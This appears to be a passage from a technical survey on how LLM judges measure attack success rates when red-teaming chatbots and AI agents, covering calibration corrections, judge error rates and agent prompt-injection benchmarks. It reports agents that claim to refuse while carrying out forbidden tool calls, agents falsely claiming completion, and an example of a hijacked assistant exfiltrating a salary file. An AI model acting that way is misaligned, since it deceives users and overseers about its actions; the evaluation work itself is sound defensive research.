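Labels are expensive, so testers will want to reuse them for the next agent or attack. Rogan–Gladen is better suited to this than PPI or PPI++. Suppose the calibration set comes from a weak agent on which attacks succeed 50% of the time. The judge measures 47.4%, so ordinary PPI adds 2.6 points. The tester then moves to a stronger agent, for which the true rate is 5% and the judge measures 13.3%. PPI adds the same 2.6 points and gives 15.9%. PPI++ starts from the old agent's 50% and gives 28%, with the same sample sizes as before.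 Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 5%.

Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen only requires the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate to stay the same, whereas PPI requires a constant average error, and that error changes with the true success rate.

But a judge's error rates can also differ between agents. A judge is probably more likely to misread an agent that quotes the attacker's instruction while refusing it than one that ignores the instruction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be, using MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam whose correct answers are known. Judges read the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without the final answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of only 0.09 on Gemma's reasoning, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

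| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing Qwen's labels made the wrong answer much more wrong. When two models share the same error rates, the false positive rate cancels out, and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by *J*. A shared correction therefore never reverses a wrong ranking and always makes the gap look larger. PPI++ with separate labels got the direction right but tripled the size of the lead.

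Fiedler also derives the bias that reuse adds to a single rate. In the terms used here, it is

bias = [*T* × (change in sensitivity) + (1 − *T*) × (change in false positive rate)] / *J*

where each change is the judge's rate on the new agent minus its rate on the old one, and *J* comes from the old agent. Take the judge from *ATTCK-R* and a true rate of 5%. If its false positive rate is three points higher on the new agent, the corrected ASR is 3.8 points too high. If its sensitivity is three points higher, the error is only 0.2 points.

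At high success rates, the judge's sensitivity matters more. Rahman and colleagues report that their method beats X-Teaming, a rival attack, by 3.4 percentage points at an attack success rate of about 70%. The judge could produce that gap by itself if it were about four points more sensitive to violations in one method's conversations. Rahman and colleagues argue that the same judge affects both methods equally, but they acknowledge that its errors may vary between target models and types of harm.

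Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, that is a good reason not to share labels, but an interval that includes zero is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. In mathematics the interval included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. Ruling out small differences in error rates also takes many labels. With a false positive rate near 10%, a tester needs about 740 labelled failures per agent to measure the difference between two agents' rates to within three points, which is enough to calibrate each agent separately.

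Replacing the judge takes much less work, because the labels describe the responses and the tester can compute the new judge's error rates on the old labelled cases. The same applies after any change to the judge's prompt, even a small one. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied only the share of "yes" and "no" verdicts among the examples in a judge's prompt. Using mostly "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one video question-answering benchmark and 15.6 on another. Mostly "no" examples had no comparable effect.

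### Noise and bias

A judge can give different verdicts on the same response, so testers often ask it several times and take the majority verdict. This reduces noise, the random variation between verdicts, but not bias, an error that the judge makes consistently. Taking the majority of five independent votes raises an 80% chance of a correct verdict to 94%, but it also raises an 80% chance of a wrong verdict to 94%.

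Averaging the judge's votes, instead of taking the majority, gives the same expected ASR as a single vote. Fiedler ran Mistral Large five times on each test question and averaged the verdicts. On the law questions, Gemma's averaged score was 72.3%, but its true accuracy was 33.4%. A majority vote changes the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate, so a tester who uses one has to use the same number of votes on the calibration set.

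Running more attacks doesn't remove the judge's bias either. With 100,000 attempts, the judge from *ATTCK-R* would measure a true rate of 5% as 13.3%, plus or minus 0.2 points. Using several different judges can cancel the errors they don't share, but it won't help if they all mistake a polite summary of the attacker's instructions for obedience. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* recommends balancing the examples and averaging over at least four different sets of them, but finds that even then the judge is unreliable on individual items and still needs to be checked against human judgments.

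### Calibration of scores

"Calibration" has a second meaning for judges that return a probability instead of a yes or no. Their scores are *calibrated* if they match how often attacks succeed. For example, 80% of the responses that score 0.8 should be successful attacks. A score of 8 on a ten-point scale, like the one Hofer and colleagues use, can't be read as an 80% chance of success unless the tester has checked it against labels.

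To check it, the tester groups labelled responses by score and compares the average score in each group with the share of real successes. The following 200 responses are invented:

| Judge's score | Responses | Average score | Real successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 130 | 0.05 | 4 | 3% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 | 3 | 15% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 20 | 0.60 | 5 | 25% |
| Above 0.75 | 30 | 0.90 | 18 | 60% |

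This judge is overconfident in every group. Averaging its scores would give an ASR of 27%, but the true rate is 15%. Each group needs enough cases for a meaningful comparison. For example, 5 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true share from 9% to 49%, which is still well below 0.60. The simplest correction is to replace each score with the share of successes in its group, which makes the average score on these responses equal the true ASR.

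That correction works only while the true success rate stays about the same. If a score of 0.8 is correct when half of all attacks succeed, the same evidence justifies a probability of only 17% when 5% succeed. A calibrated score can also be useless for telling successful attacks from failed ones. A judge that gave all 200 of these responses a score of 0.15 would be perfectly calibrated but have a *J* of zero.

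A judge's scores can also be right on average but wrong for particular groups, such as too high for one agent and too low for another. Judges tend to favour models from their own family, which *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats as overconfidence about one group of answers. The paper adjusts the judge's scores after the fact so that they are calibrated within many groups at once, including some that the tester hasn't specified. Its experiments use judges that predict which of two answers people prefer. For attack tests, the equivalent check is to make the table above separately for each agent and each type of attack, which again multiplies the number of labels needed.

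## Judges compared with human labels on chatbot answers

The corrections in the previous section require a judge's sensitivity and false positive rate. The largest sets of human labels for measuring these come from chatbots, where each labelled case is a single answer to a jailbreak. These labels are still useful for agents because testers use the same kinds of judge on both, either a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers or a general chat model with a grading prompt. A first-response score is also based on a single output. Agent studies often have far fewer labels. For example, *SynChain* (2026), which attacks agents that operate a computer, checks its judge against people on 100 recorded runs, while one audit of chatbot judges uses 6,642 labelled answers.

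### Near-chance accuracy on answers that another judge had flagged

That audit comes from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a widely used set of 400, and tested them on four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen3 32B. They used five attack methods, the simplest of which sends the request unchanged and samples many answers. People then rated answers from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 ("partial compliance") or higher counted as harmful. The raters judged whether the model was complying, so instructions that wouldn't work in practice could still count as harmful.

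The researchers rated 2,370 answers. Workers hired through Labelbox, a data-labelling company, rated the other 4,272 after passing a ten-question quiz. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the workers' assignments, they agreed with the workers on whether an answer was harmful 95% of the time.

The researchers used these labels to test four published safety judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. For the main comparison they kept 2,746 answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of model and attack, so random guessing would be right half the time. Many of the judges did little better. On requests sent unchanged, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Mistakes by the human raters can't explain these low scores, since a perfect judge would still score about 95% if 5% of the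 labels were wrong.

A judge that returns a score can rank answers correctly and still have low accuracy if its cut-off is in the wrong place. It might, for example, call too many answers harmful. Schwinn and colleagues therefore also computed the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for one that guesses. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so moving the cut-off would not have helped much.

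These figures describe a selected set of hard cases. Most attacks fail, and one of the five methods makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so labelling every answer would have meant paying people to read mostly refusals. Schwinn and colleagues scored all answers with a fifth judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, and sent people only the answers it flagged as harmful. Every harmless answer in the set is therefore one that StrongREJECT wrongly flagged. Nobody labelled the answers it judged harmless, so the audit can't measure how many successful attacks StrongREJECT missed.

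The flagged answers still matter for an ASR because they are the ones a tester using StrongREJECT would count as successes. The audit suggests that rescoring them with one of the other four judges would do little to separate the real successes from the false positives.

### The same classifier at 90% accuracy

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) got a very different result for the HarmBench classifier. He used the 596 answers in HarmBench's validation set, which cover many attacks and models, and treated the majority vote of three annotators as the correct label. He compared the classifier with three small open chat models prompted to answer "yes" or "no". The last two columns of this table are not in the paper but follow from its figures, which imply that a majority of annotators judged about 270 of the 596 answers harmful.

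| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 1% | 3% |
| Human majority | | | | 45% |

The measured ASR on the same answers ranges from 3% to 53% depending on the judge. A judge can have high precision and still greatly underestimate the ASR. Qwen2.5-7B was right about 94% of the answers it marked as successes, so a tester who checked only those might trust it, but it missed five out of six successful attacks. Gao recommends multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, but for Qwen2.5-7B this would lower the estimate from 8.4% to 7.9%, further from the true rate.

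The prompted judges might have done better with a more careful setup. Gao didn't tune their prompt, compressed the models to run on a single free graphics card, and cut each answer off after 512 tokens. He left larger commercial models to future work.

Prompted judges' scores varied widely in other comparisons with human labels. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) tested several models as judges on StrongREJECT's labelled answers, 21% of which were successful jailbreaks. The plain prompted judges had F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) between 0.07 and 0.58. A judge that marked every answer as a success would have scored 0.35. When Rahman and colleagues chose the judge described in the previous section, it had an F1 of 0.86 on their 279 samples, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.62 for Qwen3-8B.

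*DoubtProbe* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.983 between GPT-4o and the majority of three human experts, on 50 answers from each type of attack. GPT-4o scored highest of several candidates on that sample, so the figure probably overstates its agreement somewhat. If most of the sampled attacks failed, a judge could also get a high agreement score while missing many of the successful ones.

### Why the two audits disagree

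The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 90% of the answers in Gao's study, but only 45% to 58% of the answers to unchanged requests in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues. Gao used a compressed copy of the classifier, but it gave the same verdict as the original on 98.7% of answers, so the difference in accuracy must come from the answers or the labels.

The way the answers were selected could by itself produce most of the gap. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and judge A flags 90 of those and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Judge B has the same error rates and tends to make its mistakes on the same answers. Among the 180 answers that A flagged, B flags 85 of the 90 harmful ones and 80 of the 90 harmless ones. B judges 90% of the 1,000 answers correctly, but only 95 of the 180 that A flagged, or 53%, which is close to chance.

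The two sets of labels may also follow different definitions of harm. HarmBench built its validation set to test this classifier, so its labels probably follow the definition the classifier learned. Schwinn and colleagues wrote their own five-point scale, on which a hedged and incomplete answer counts as harmful. Some of the classifier errors they count could be disagreements about where partial compliance begins.

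The HarmBench classifier is a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. Schwinn and colleagues also tested it on answers from newer models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, which may refuse or hedge in ways it never saw in training. The classifier can still be useful despite its age. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared four judges with human labels, and the HarmBench classifier agreed with people best, both on models with added defences and on models without them.

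Gao's figures are the better guide for an evaluation that resembles HarmBench's validation set. For a new attack on a new model, neither audit gives an error rate that a tester could use in a correction formula.

### Errors that depend on the model, the attack and the topic

Schwinn and colleagues found large differences in judge accuracy between attacks, between individual requests and between topics, and slightly lower accuracy on the answers of smaller models. Constant error rates would be easy to correct for, even if they were high, but these vary, and the effects of attack and model interact. Unchanged requests were among the hardest cases to judge when Llama 3.1 8B answered them, but considerably easier when Gemma 27B did. A tester therefore can't correct the scores by measuring one adjustment for each attack and another for each model and adding them up.

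Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still compare them unfairly. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against both models, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. Its sensitivity and false positive rate are 76% and 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second, so the measured attack success rate is 46% for the first and 60% for the second. The judge is too strict about what counts as a successful attack on the first model and too lenient on the second, so the first looks safer even though attacks succeed equally often against both.

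Chouldechova and colleagues collect signs that judge errors vary between models and attacks in practice. A 2024 jailbreak study found that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook safe answers from Claude 2.1 for harmful ones, but rarely did so with other models. HarmBench found that the measured attack success rate fell as models wrote longer answers. More text at the end of a harmful answer shouldn't make it harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's errors vary with length. The type of attack can also affect errors. Adding strings of nonsense to a request may make the model reply with something confused or made up, and judges may flag such replies more often.

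### What a change of judge does to scores and rankings

Even the wording of the judge's instructions can change an ASR substantially. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected answers from six models to all 400 HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them with 12 different prompts that all gave the same definition of harm. Depending on the prompt, DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and GPT-4.1's from 3.2% to 5.2%. Rates differed by up to 20.1 points even between prompts that had the same structure and description of the judge's role and differed only in phrasing.

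DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every prompt, but the order of the models in the middle depended on the prompt. For example, GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under some prompts and safer under others. Without human labels, there is no way to know which prompt's results were right.

Most of this instability probably comes from the 100 requests about copyright. Their harmful rate changed by 39.6 points between prompts, while no other topic's rate changed by more than 5.4. Whether a paraphrase reproduces a protected text is a matter of opinion, and a judge's verdict seems to depend on small details of the prompt.

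Replacing the judge altogether can change the results even more. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) studied Garak, an open-source scanner that sends a model many kinds of attack and reports an attack success rate (ASR) for each. Most of Garak's built-in judges (82%) are simple rules, such as a search for typical refusal phrases. Erez and colleagues ran 25 categories of attack on three models and had Grok 4.1 judge the same roughly 23,000 answers as Garak's judges. The two verdicts differed on more than 5% of answers in 22 categories and on more than half in six, including 97% in the "misleading" category.

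To find out which judge was better, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for an independent verdict on the answers in those 22 categories. Garak's own judges agreed with its verdicts 72% of the time, and Grok agreed 89% of the time. The paper often calls these figures accuracy, but they measure agreement with another language model. The evidence that GPT-5.2 was right comes from one of the researchers, who labelled a sample of 200 answers and agreed with it on 93% of them.

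Two of the categories test prompt injection, though on single answers and without tools. On "latent injection", Garak's rules agreed with GPT-5.2 on 89.3% of answers, compared with 91.3% for Grok and only 74.7% for the smaller model Phi-4. On "prompt inject", the rules agreed with GPT-5.2 on 79.7%, and both Grok and Phi-4 did better, at 91.0% and 92.0%. A language model is therefore not always better than a rule, and which one is better can change between two similar types of attack.

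Erez and colleagues also convert a judge's disagreement with GPT-5.2 into an uncertainty interval around the ASR, which reaches ±33 points in the worst case. This is an upper limit, because the ASR shifts by the full amount only if all the disagreements go in the same direction. Otherwise, they partly cancel out.

A change of judge can reverse a ranking, as an older example from Chouldechova and colleagues shows. In a 2024 study, the same attack had these success rates:

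| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

Haiku was the safer of the two models when judged by the rules, but much less safe than the other when judged by ChatGPT. Both models are long out of date, so the figures are only of historical interest, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the models' age. In another of their examples, a judge that matches fixed strings gave an attack an ASR of 0% on every model, while a different judge gave it an ASR as high as 43% on GPT models.

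Two ASRs can also be incomparable when the judge is the same. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The paper's method was scored on the best of 392 answers per request, and the rival on a single answer. To test the effect of extra attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues sent unchanged requests to Llama 2 fifty times each, with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on that model, though with a slightly different judge.

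Some conclusions hold when the judge changes. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much guardrails contribute to a model's refusals, re-scored its stored answers with four different judges. The ASRs changed, partly because the judges disagreed on whether working attack code with the harmful part left out counts as a success. But the study's main comparison showed a statistically significant difference in the same direction under all four judges. Changing the judge is much less likely to overturn a large effect than a gap of a few points between two models.

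### Agreement among judges

Agreement among several judges is not a reliable substitute for human labels. Schwinn and colleagues measured how often their four judges agreed on each of the 100 requests. On several requests, the judges agreed almost every time and were mostly wrong. The average of the four scores didn't clearly correlate with the human ratings either.

The judges make many of the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues picked out the answers that all the other judges got wrong and looked at how the remaining judge did on them. Three of the judges, which were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, were right only 17% to 30% of the time on these answers. If the errors were independent, accuracy would have stayed about the same. (Some of these cases may be human mistakes, since a wrong label makes every judge look wrong at once.)

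Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts a number on the problem with a formula from survey statistics:

effective number of judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task unrelated to safety. Each item had labels from 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/*φ*, or 2.6.

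All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right about 290 of them, or 91%. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. The panel also did no better than its best member. On one of the three datasets, the majority vote was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. Erez and colleagues found a smaller gap in their scanner data, where the majority vote of three judges agreed with GPT-5.2 88.1% of the time, compared with 89.3% for Grok alone.

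*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for judging which of two answers is better: ten open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Errors had an average correlation of 0.24 between different models and 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training, so choosing unrelated models helps somewhat. Both estimates come from material that is easier to label than attacks on agents, for which the effective number of judges is unknown. For a tester with a small labelling budget, disagreement between judges is probably more useful than agreement, because it identifies cases that a person should check.

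### From chatbot answers to tool calls

None of these error rates can be carried over to agents, because a judge of chatbot answers decides whether a text is harmful, while a judge of agents decides whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. The second question is in some ways easier in the salary-file example from the first section. Checking whether the recipient's address is the attacker's leaves much less room for interpretation than judging a paraphrase of a copyrighted song. A prompted judge that sees the tool call and the attacker's goal could well be more accurate than the judges in these studies.

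A classifier trained on harmful chatbot answers could do much worse at scoring attacks on agents. An email with a spreadsheet attached doesn't resemble the dangerous instructions the classifier was trained to recognise. The email is a security breach only because the user didn't ask for it, so the judge needs to see the user's request as well as the agent's output.

A refusal placed before a harmful answer can mislead a judge, and this weakness probably matters for agents. Gao took harmful answers that each judge had correctly flagged and added one sentence of refusal at the start, leaving the rest unchanged. The three prompted judges then reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts. The HarmBench classifier reversed only 0.4%, although a search that used the classifier's own weights reversed 21 of 30. In an audit of 80 reversed cases, all of which still contained the harmful content,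 the added sentence also misled one of the two human annotators twice.

Agents produce this combination of refusal and compliance without anyone editing their output. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools for working with sensitive records, such as patient data, and asked them to do things that the rules of the setting forbade. Code checked the tool calls. All six models sometimes attempted a forbidden call and then refused in their final message. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, this happened 219 times. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared how models respond to the same unsafe requests with and without tools. With tools, models acted unsafely on up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

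In both studies the user makes the harmful request, so the results don't show how often an agent says it refuses an instruction from a planted email but carries it out anyway. A judge that reads only the agent's text would count every such case as a failed attack. For example, if the agent writes "I can't share confidential files" and then sends the salary file in its next tool call, the judge needs to see that tool call to recognize that the attack succeeded.

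## Judges compared with people and system records on agent runs

Judges that can see an agent's tool calls agree with people much more often than the chatbot judges in the previous section did. Five benchmarks of attacks on agents compare their automatic verdicts with human labels, and the main agreement figures range from 89% to 98%.

The benchmarks test different things. *VPI-BENCH* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) puts the attacker's instructions in web pages, chat messages and emails that an agent sees on its screen. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) attacks teams of four agents that share a task. In *SynChain*, the attacker has tampered with the model, which then plants harmful instructions in files that the agent reuses later. *LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives dangerous requests to an agent that controls a real Linux system. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li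 and colleagues, 2026) hides instructions in the ordinary content of Android apps.

The intervals in this table follow from the sample sizes. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Study | Judge | What the judge reads | Sample | Who labelled | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
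| Cao and colleagues | Majority of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | User's task, attacker's task, log of the run | 100 random runs | The researchers | 98% on attempted attacks, 95% on completed ones | 93–99%, 89–98% |
| Kavathekar and colleagues | Code and GPT-4o | Log of the run | 140 runs chosen as representative | The researchers | Average F1 of 89% | Needs counts |
| *SynChain* | A language model | Evidence of what the agent executed | 100 runs, stratified random sample | People who couldn't see the judge's verdicts | 96%, κ = 0.911 | 90–98% |
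| Zhang and colleagues, *LITMUS*: system state | GPT-4o | Dialogue and output of inspection commands | 351 runs | Two students per run | 98%, κ = 0.960 | 96–99% |
| Zhang and colleagues, *LITMUS*: agent's words | GPT-4o | Request and final message | The same 351 runs | Two students per run | 96%, κ = 0.918 | 93–98% |
| Chen and colleagues | A language model, after code has settled the clear cases | Task, results of the code, log of the run | 76 ambiguous runs | People | 92.1% | 84–96% |

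Only part of this evidence concerns indirect prompt injection: 100 runs from Cao and colleagues, 76 from Chen and colleagues and perhaps two dozen from *TAMAS*, all with agents built on models from 2025 or earlier. In the *LITMUS* sample the user makes the dangerous request directly, and *SynChain* involves no outside text.

### What 96 out of 100 supports

*SynChain* publishes the full counts behind the 96%. The judge marked 36 of the 100 runs as successful attacks. People confirmed 32 of those and found no success among the other 64. The judge's sensitivity was therefore 32 of 32, and its false positive rate was 4 of 68, or 5.9%.

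Neither rate is known precisely. A judge that finds all 32 successes could still have a true sensitivity of 89%, and the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 2% to 14%. With perfect sensitivity, a true ASR of 5% would be measured as 7% at the low end of that range and as 18% at the high end. So a tester can't determine from an audit of 100 runs with 96% agreement whether a low measured rate is nearly right or mostly false alarms.

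The kappa of 0.911 depends on how often attacks succeed. People found successful attacks in 32% of the audited runs. If the same judge, with the same error rates, scored runs in which only 5% of attacks succeeded, it would still agree with people 94% of the time, but its kappa would drop to 0.62 and more than half of the successes it marked would be false.

*SynChain* also tests whether the judge's errors lean in one direction. It uses McNemar's test, which looks only at the runs where the judge and the people disagree and asks whether the two kinds of disagreement are equally common. The result is *p* = 0.125, which the paper takes as no evidence of a systematic difference. But all four disagreements were false alarms, so the imbalance was already as large as it could be. If each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, the chance that all four go the same way is

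2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

With four disagreements, no possible result has a lower *p*. Five disagreements, all on the same side, would give 0.063 and six would give 0.031, so *p* can't fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 with fewer than six disagreements.

An audit of this size had little chance of reaching six. Suppose the judge never misses a success but raises false alarms on 5.9% of failed attacks, so all its errors inflate the ASR. An audit of 100 similar runs would then produce six or more false alarms only about one time in five. Detecting such a judge four times out of five would take about 200 runs. The paper acknowledges that its judge, if anything, slightly overstates the ASR, which is a better reading of the data than the *p*-value.

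The false alarms can't be spread evenly over *SynChain*'s experiments. In the hardest setting, an attack had to survive three tasks in a row while a guard model reviewed the agent's answers. Two older attacks, included for comparison, both scored 0% there on all three agents. Each attack was tested on each agent with 30 chains of tasks and three attacker's goals, which makes 540 runs in total. A false positive rate of 5.9% would have produced about 32 false alarms, but there were none. The judge's rate in this setting must be close to zero, so it is probably higher than 5.9% in some of the others. Correcting every result with the same error rates would therefore make some results less accurate.

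The other studies support weaker conclusions, because an accuracy figure alone doesn't show whether a judge's errors were false alarms or misses. Cao and colleagues report that in 95 of 100 runs their judges were right about whether the attack was completed. If half of the attacks succeeded, five false alarms would mean a false positive rate of 10% and a measured ASR five percentage points too high, while five misses would mean a sensitivity of 90% and a measured ASR five points too low.

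Their study also found that a majority vote among three judges was barely more accurate than GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o was right about attempted attacks in 97 of 100 runs and about completed ones in 95. The majority vote was right in 98 and 95, a gain of one correct verdict out of 200. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the weakest on attempted attacks, at 91. A tester with this budget could have used one judge and spent the rest on human labels.

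Cao and colleagues also tested all three of these judges as agents, and *TAMAS* uses GPT-4o in both roles too. Judges tend to favour models from their own family, but neither study reports how accurate each judge was on runs where it was also the agent. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in *LITMUS* by using GPT-4o only as the judge, and they report errors separately for three of the agents they tested. When reading the system's state, GPT-4o made three errors in 117 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two in 117 runs each of DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. There is no sign of a difference between agents, but with so few errors, only a large one would have shown up.

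### Why agreement is higher than on chatbot answers

Part of the reason is the one suggested in the previous section: judges of agent runs usually have an easier question to answer. *TAMAS* gives some evidence for this, because the benchmark includes both easy and hard questions:

| Type of attack in *TAMAS* | What counts as success | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The agent calls the attacker's tool | 100% |
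| Indirect prompt injection | The agent calls the attacker's tool | 100% |
| Impersonation of an authority | The agent calls a tool | 90% |
| Two agents colluding | The agents bring about a harmful outcome together | 90% |
| One agent giving false or useless results | A misleading output, or a failed task | 80% |
| Agents contradicting each other | A harmful output, or a failed task | 75% |

Agreement is lowest where success can mean misleading output or a failed task, which are matters of interpretation. The figures are rough because 140 runs over six types of attack leave about 23 for each. For example, if nine successes are marked correctly, six errors lower F1 to 75%. The perfect scores are also little evidence of how well GPT-4o judges. To measure the success rate of attacks that aim at a tool call, Kavathekar and colleagues use code to search the log for that call, and they use GPT-4o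 for effects that code can't easily detect.

The agent studies also used easier samples. *LITMUS* used complete sets of runs, and *SynChain* drew its sample without regard to the outcome, so both include many runs that are easy to judge. The harshest audit of chatbot judges looked only at answers that another judge had already flagged. *MobileWorldSafety* is the closest equivalent among agent studies, because its human check covers only the runs that code couldn't settle. Its 92.1% is the lowest of the plain agreement figures, though still far above chance.

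Some of the agreement comes from the way people made the labels. The students who labelled the *LITMUS* runs followed the same rules as the judge, so high agreement shows that GPT-4o applied the rules as people would, not that the rules pick out the right runs. In *VPI-Bench* and *TAMAS*, the researchers labelled their own runs, and their descriptions of the check don't mention a second annotator or any attempt to hide the judge's verdicts. *SynChain* hid the verdicts and gave its annotators only the task, the log, the final response and the files the agent had produced. People who see the judge's verdict first are likely to side with it in doubtful cases, so *SynChain*'s figures deserve more weight than its small sample suggests.

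Every study also used its own attacks. The designers of *VPI-Bench* wrote the attacker's tasks, so they could give the judge a description of each one. A tester who collects attacks from outside, or who looks for hijacked runs among an agent's ordinary work, may not have such a description, and these validation studies don't cover that situation.

### What agents claim and what they did

*LITMUS* lets researchers measure how much the judge depends on the agent's own account. For each dangerous request, the benchmark specifies in advance what would count as success in the system. If the request is to switch off the firewall, for example, a program runs a command that reports whether the firewall is active. GPT-4o reads the command's output and the dialogue, then decides whether the action took place. In a separate call, it reads only the request and the agent's final message, then decides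 whether the agent claims to have carried out the request. After each run, the benchmark restores the machine to its original state.

Zhang and colleagues ran 117 requests three times on each of six models. The two verdicts disagreed in 8.0% to 10.0% of runs, depending on the model. Treating the final message as a judge of what really happened gives the following error rates, calculated from the paper's totals:

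| Model | ASR from the system's state | ASR from the final message | Sensitivity of the final message | False positive rate of the final message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.5% | 71.5% | 93% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.8% | 71.5% | 95% | 18% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 58.1% | 60.1% | 93% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.0% | 60.2% | 95% | 14% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 55.8% | 57.0% | 94% | 10% |
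| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.6% | 42.4% | 92% | 8% |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, judging by the agent's final message gives a slightly higher attack success rate (ASR) than judging by the system's state for five of the six models, and the same ASR for the sixth. These totals contradict their argument that judging agents by their words makes them look safer than they are, although the argument holds for individual runs in which the agent acts without admitting it. The two kinds of error, missed successes and falsely reported ones, nearly cancel out only because about half of these requests succeed. With the error rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a true ASR of 5% would be measured as 12%.

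The false positives are runs in which the agent reports that it has carried out the request but the system hasn't changed. Between 7% and 12% of all claimed completions were false. False claims were most common for requests to run code, where Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex each falsely claimed success in 12% of runs. For requests to send data out of the system, GPT-5.3-Codex's reports always matched its actions, although there were only ten such requests. A judge that relies on the final message will therefore make more mistakes on some kinds of attack than on others.

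The opposite error is more worrying for security. In 2.9% to 4.8% of runs, the action took place although the final message didn't count as a success. The paper calls this covert execution and describes it as an agent saying it refuses a request it has already carried out. Some of these runs may involve no refusal, because the judge also marks a message as unsuccessful if the agent agrees to the request without confirming that it has finished.

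Errors by the judge could also account for some of the covert executions. In the human check, GPT-4o mislabelled 4.0% of the final messages and 2.0% of the system states. Zhang and colleagues compare only the 2.0% with the total disagreement of 8% to 10% and conclude that the disagreement is real. But either kind of error can create a false disagreement, so the total should be compared with their sum, about 6%. Errors by the judge therefore can't explain all of the disagreement, but they could in principle explain all of the covert executions. Cartagena and Teixeira provide better evidence that agents refuse in words while acting, because they found such cases by checking tool calls with code.

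The final message is probably a much worse guide for indirect prompt injection. In *LITMUS*, the agent answers the person who asked for the dangerous action, so it has a reason to report it. In the salary-file example, the hijacked assistant answers someone who asked only for a summary, and that summary never mentions the file. If most agents behave that way, most of the sensitivity in the table would disappear.

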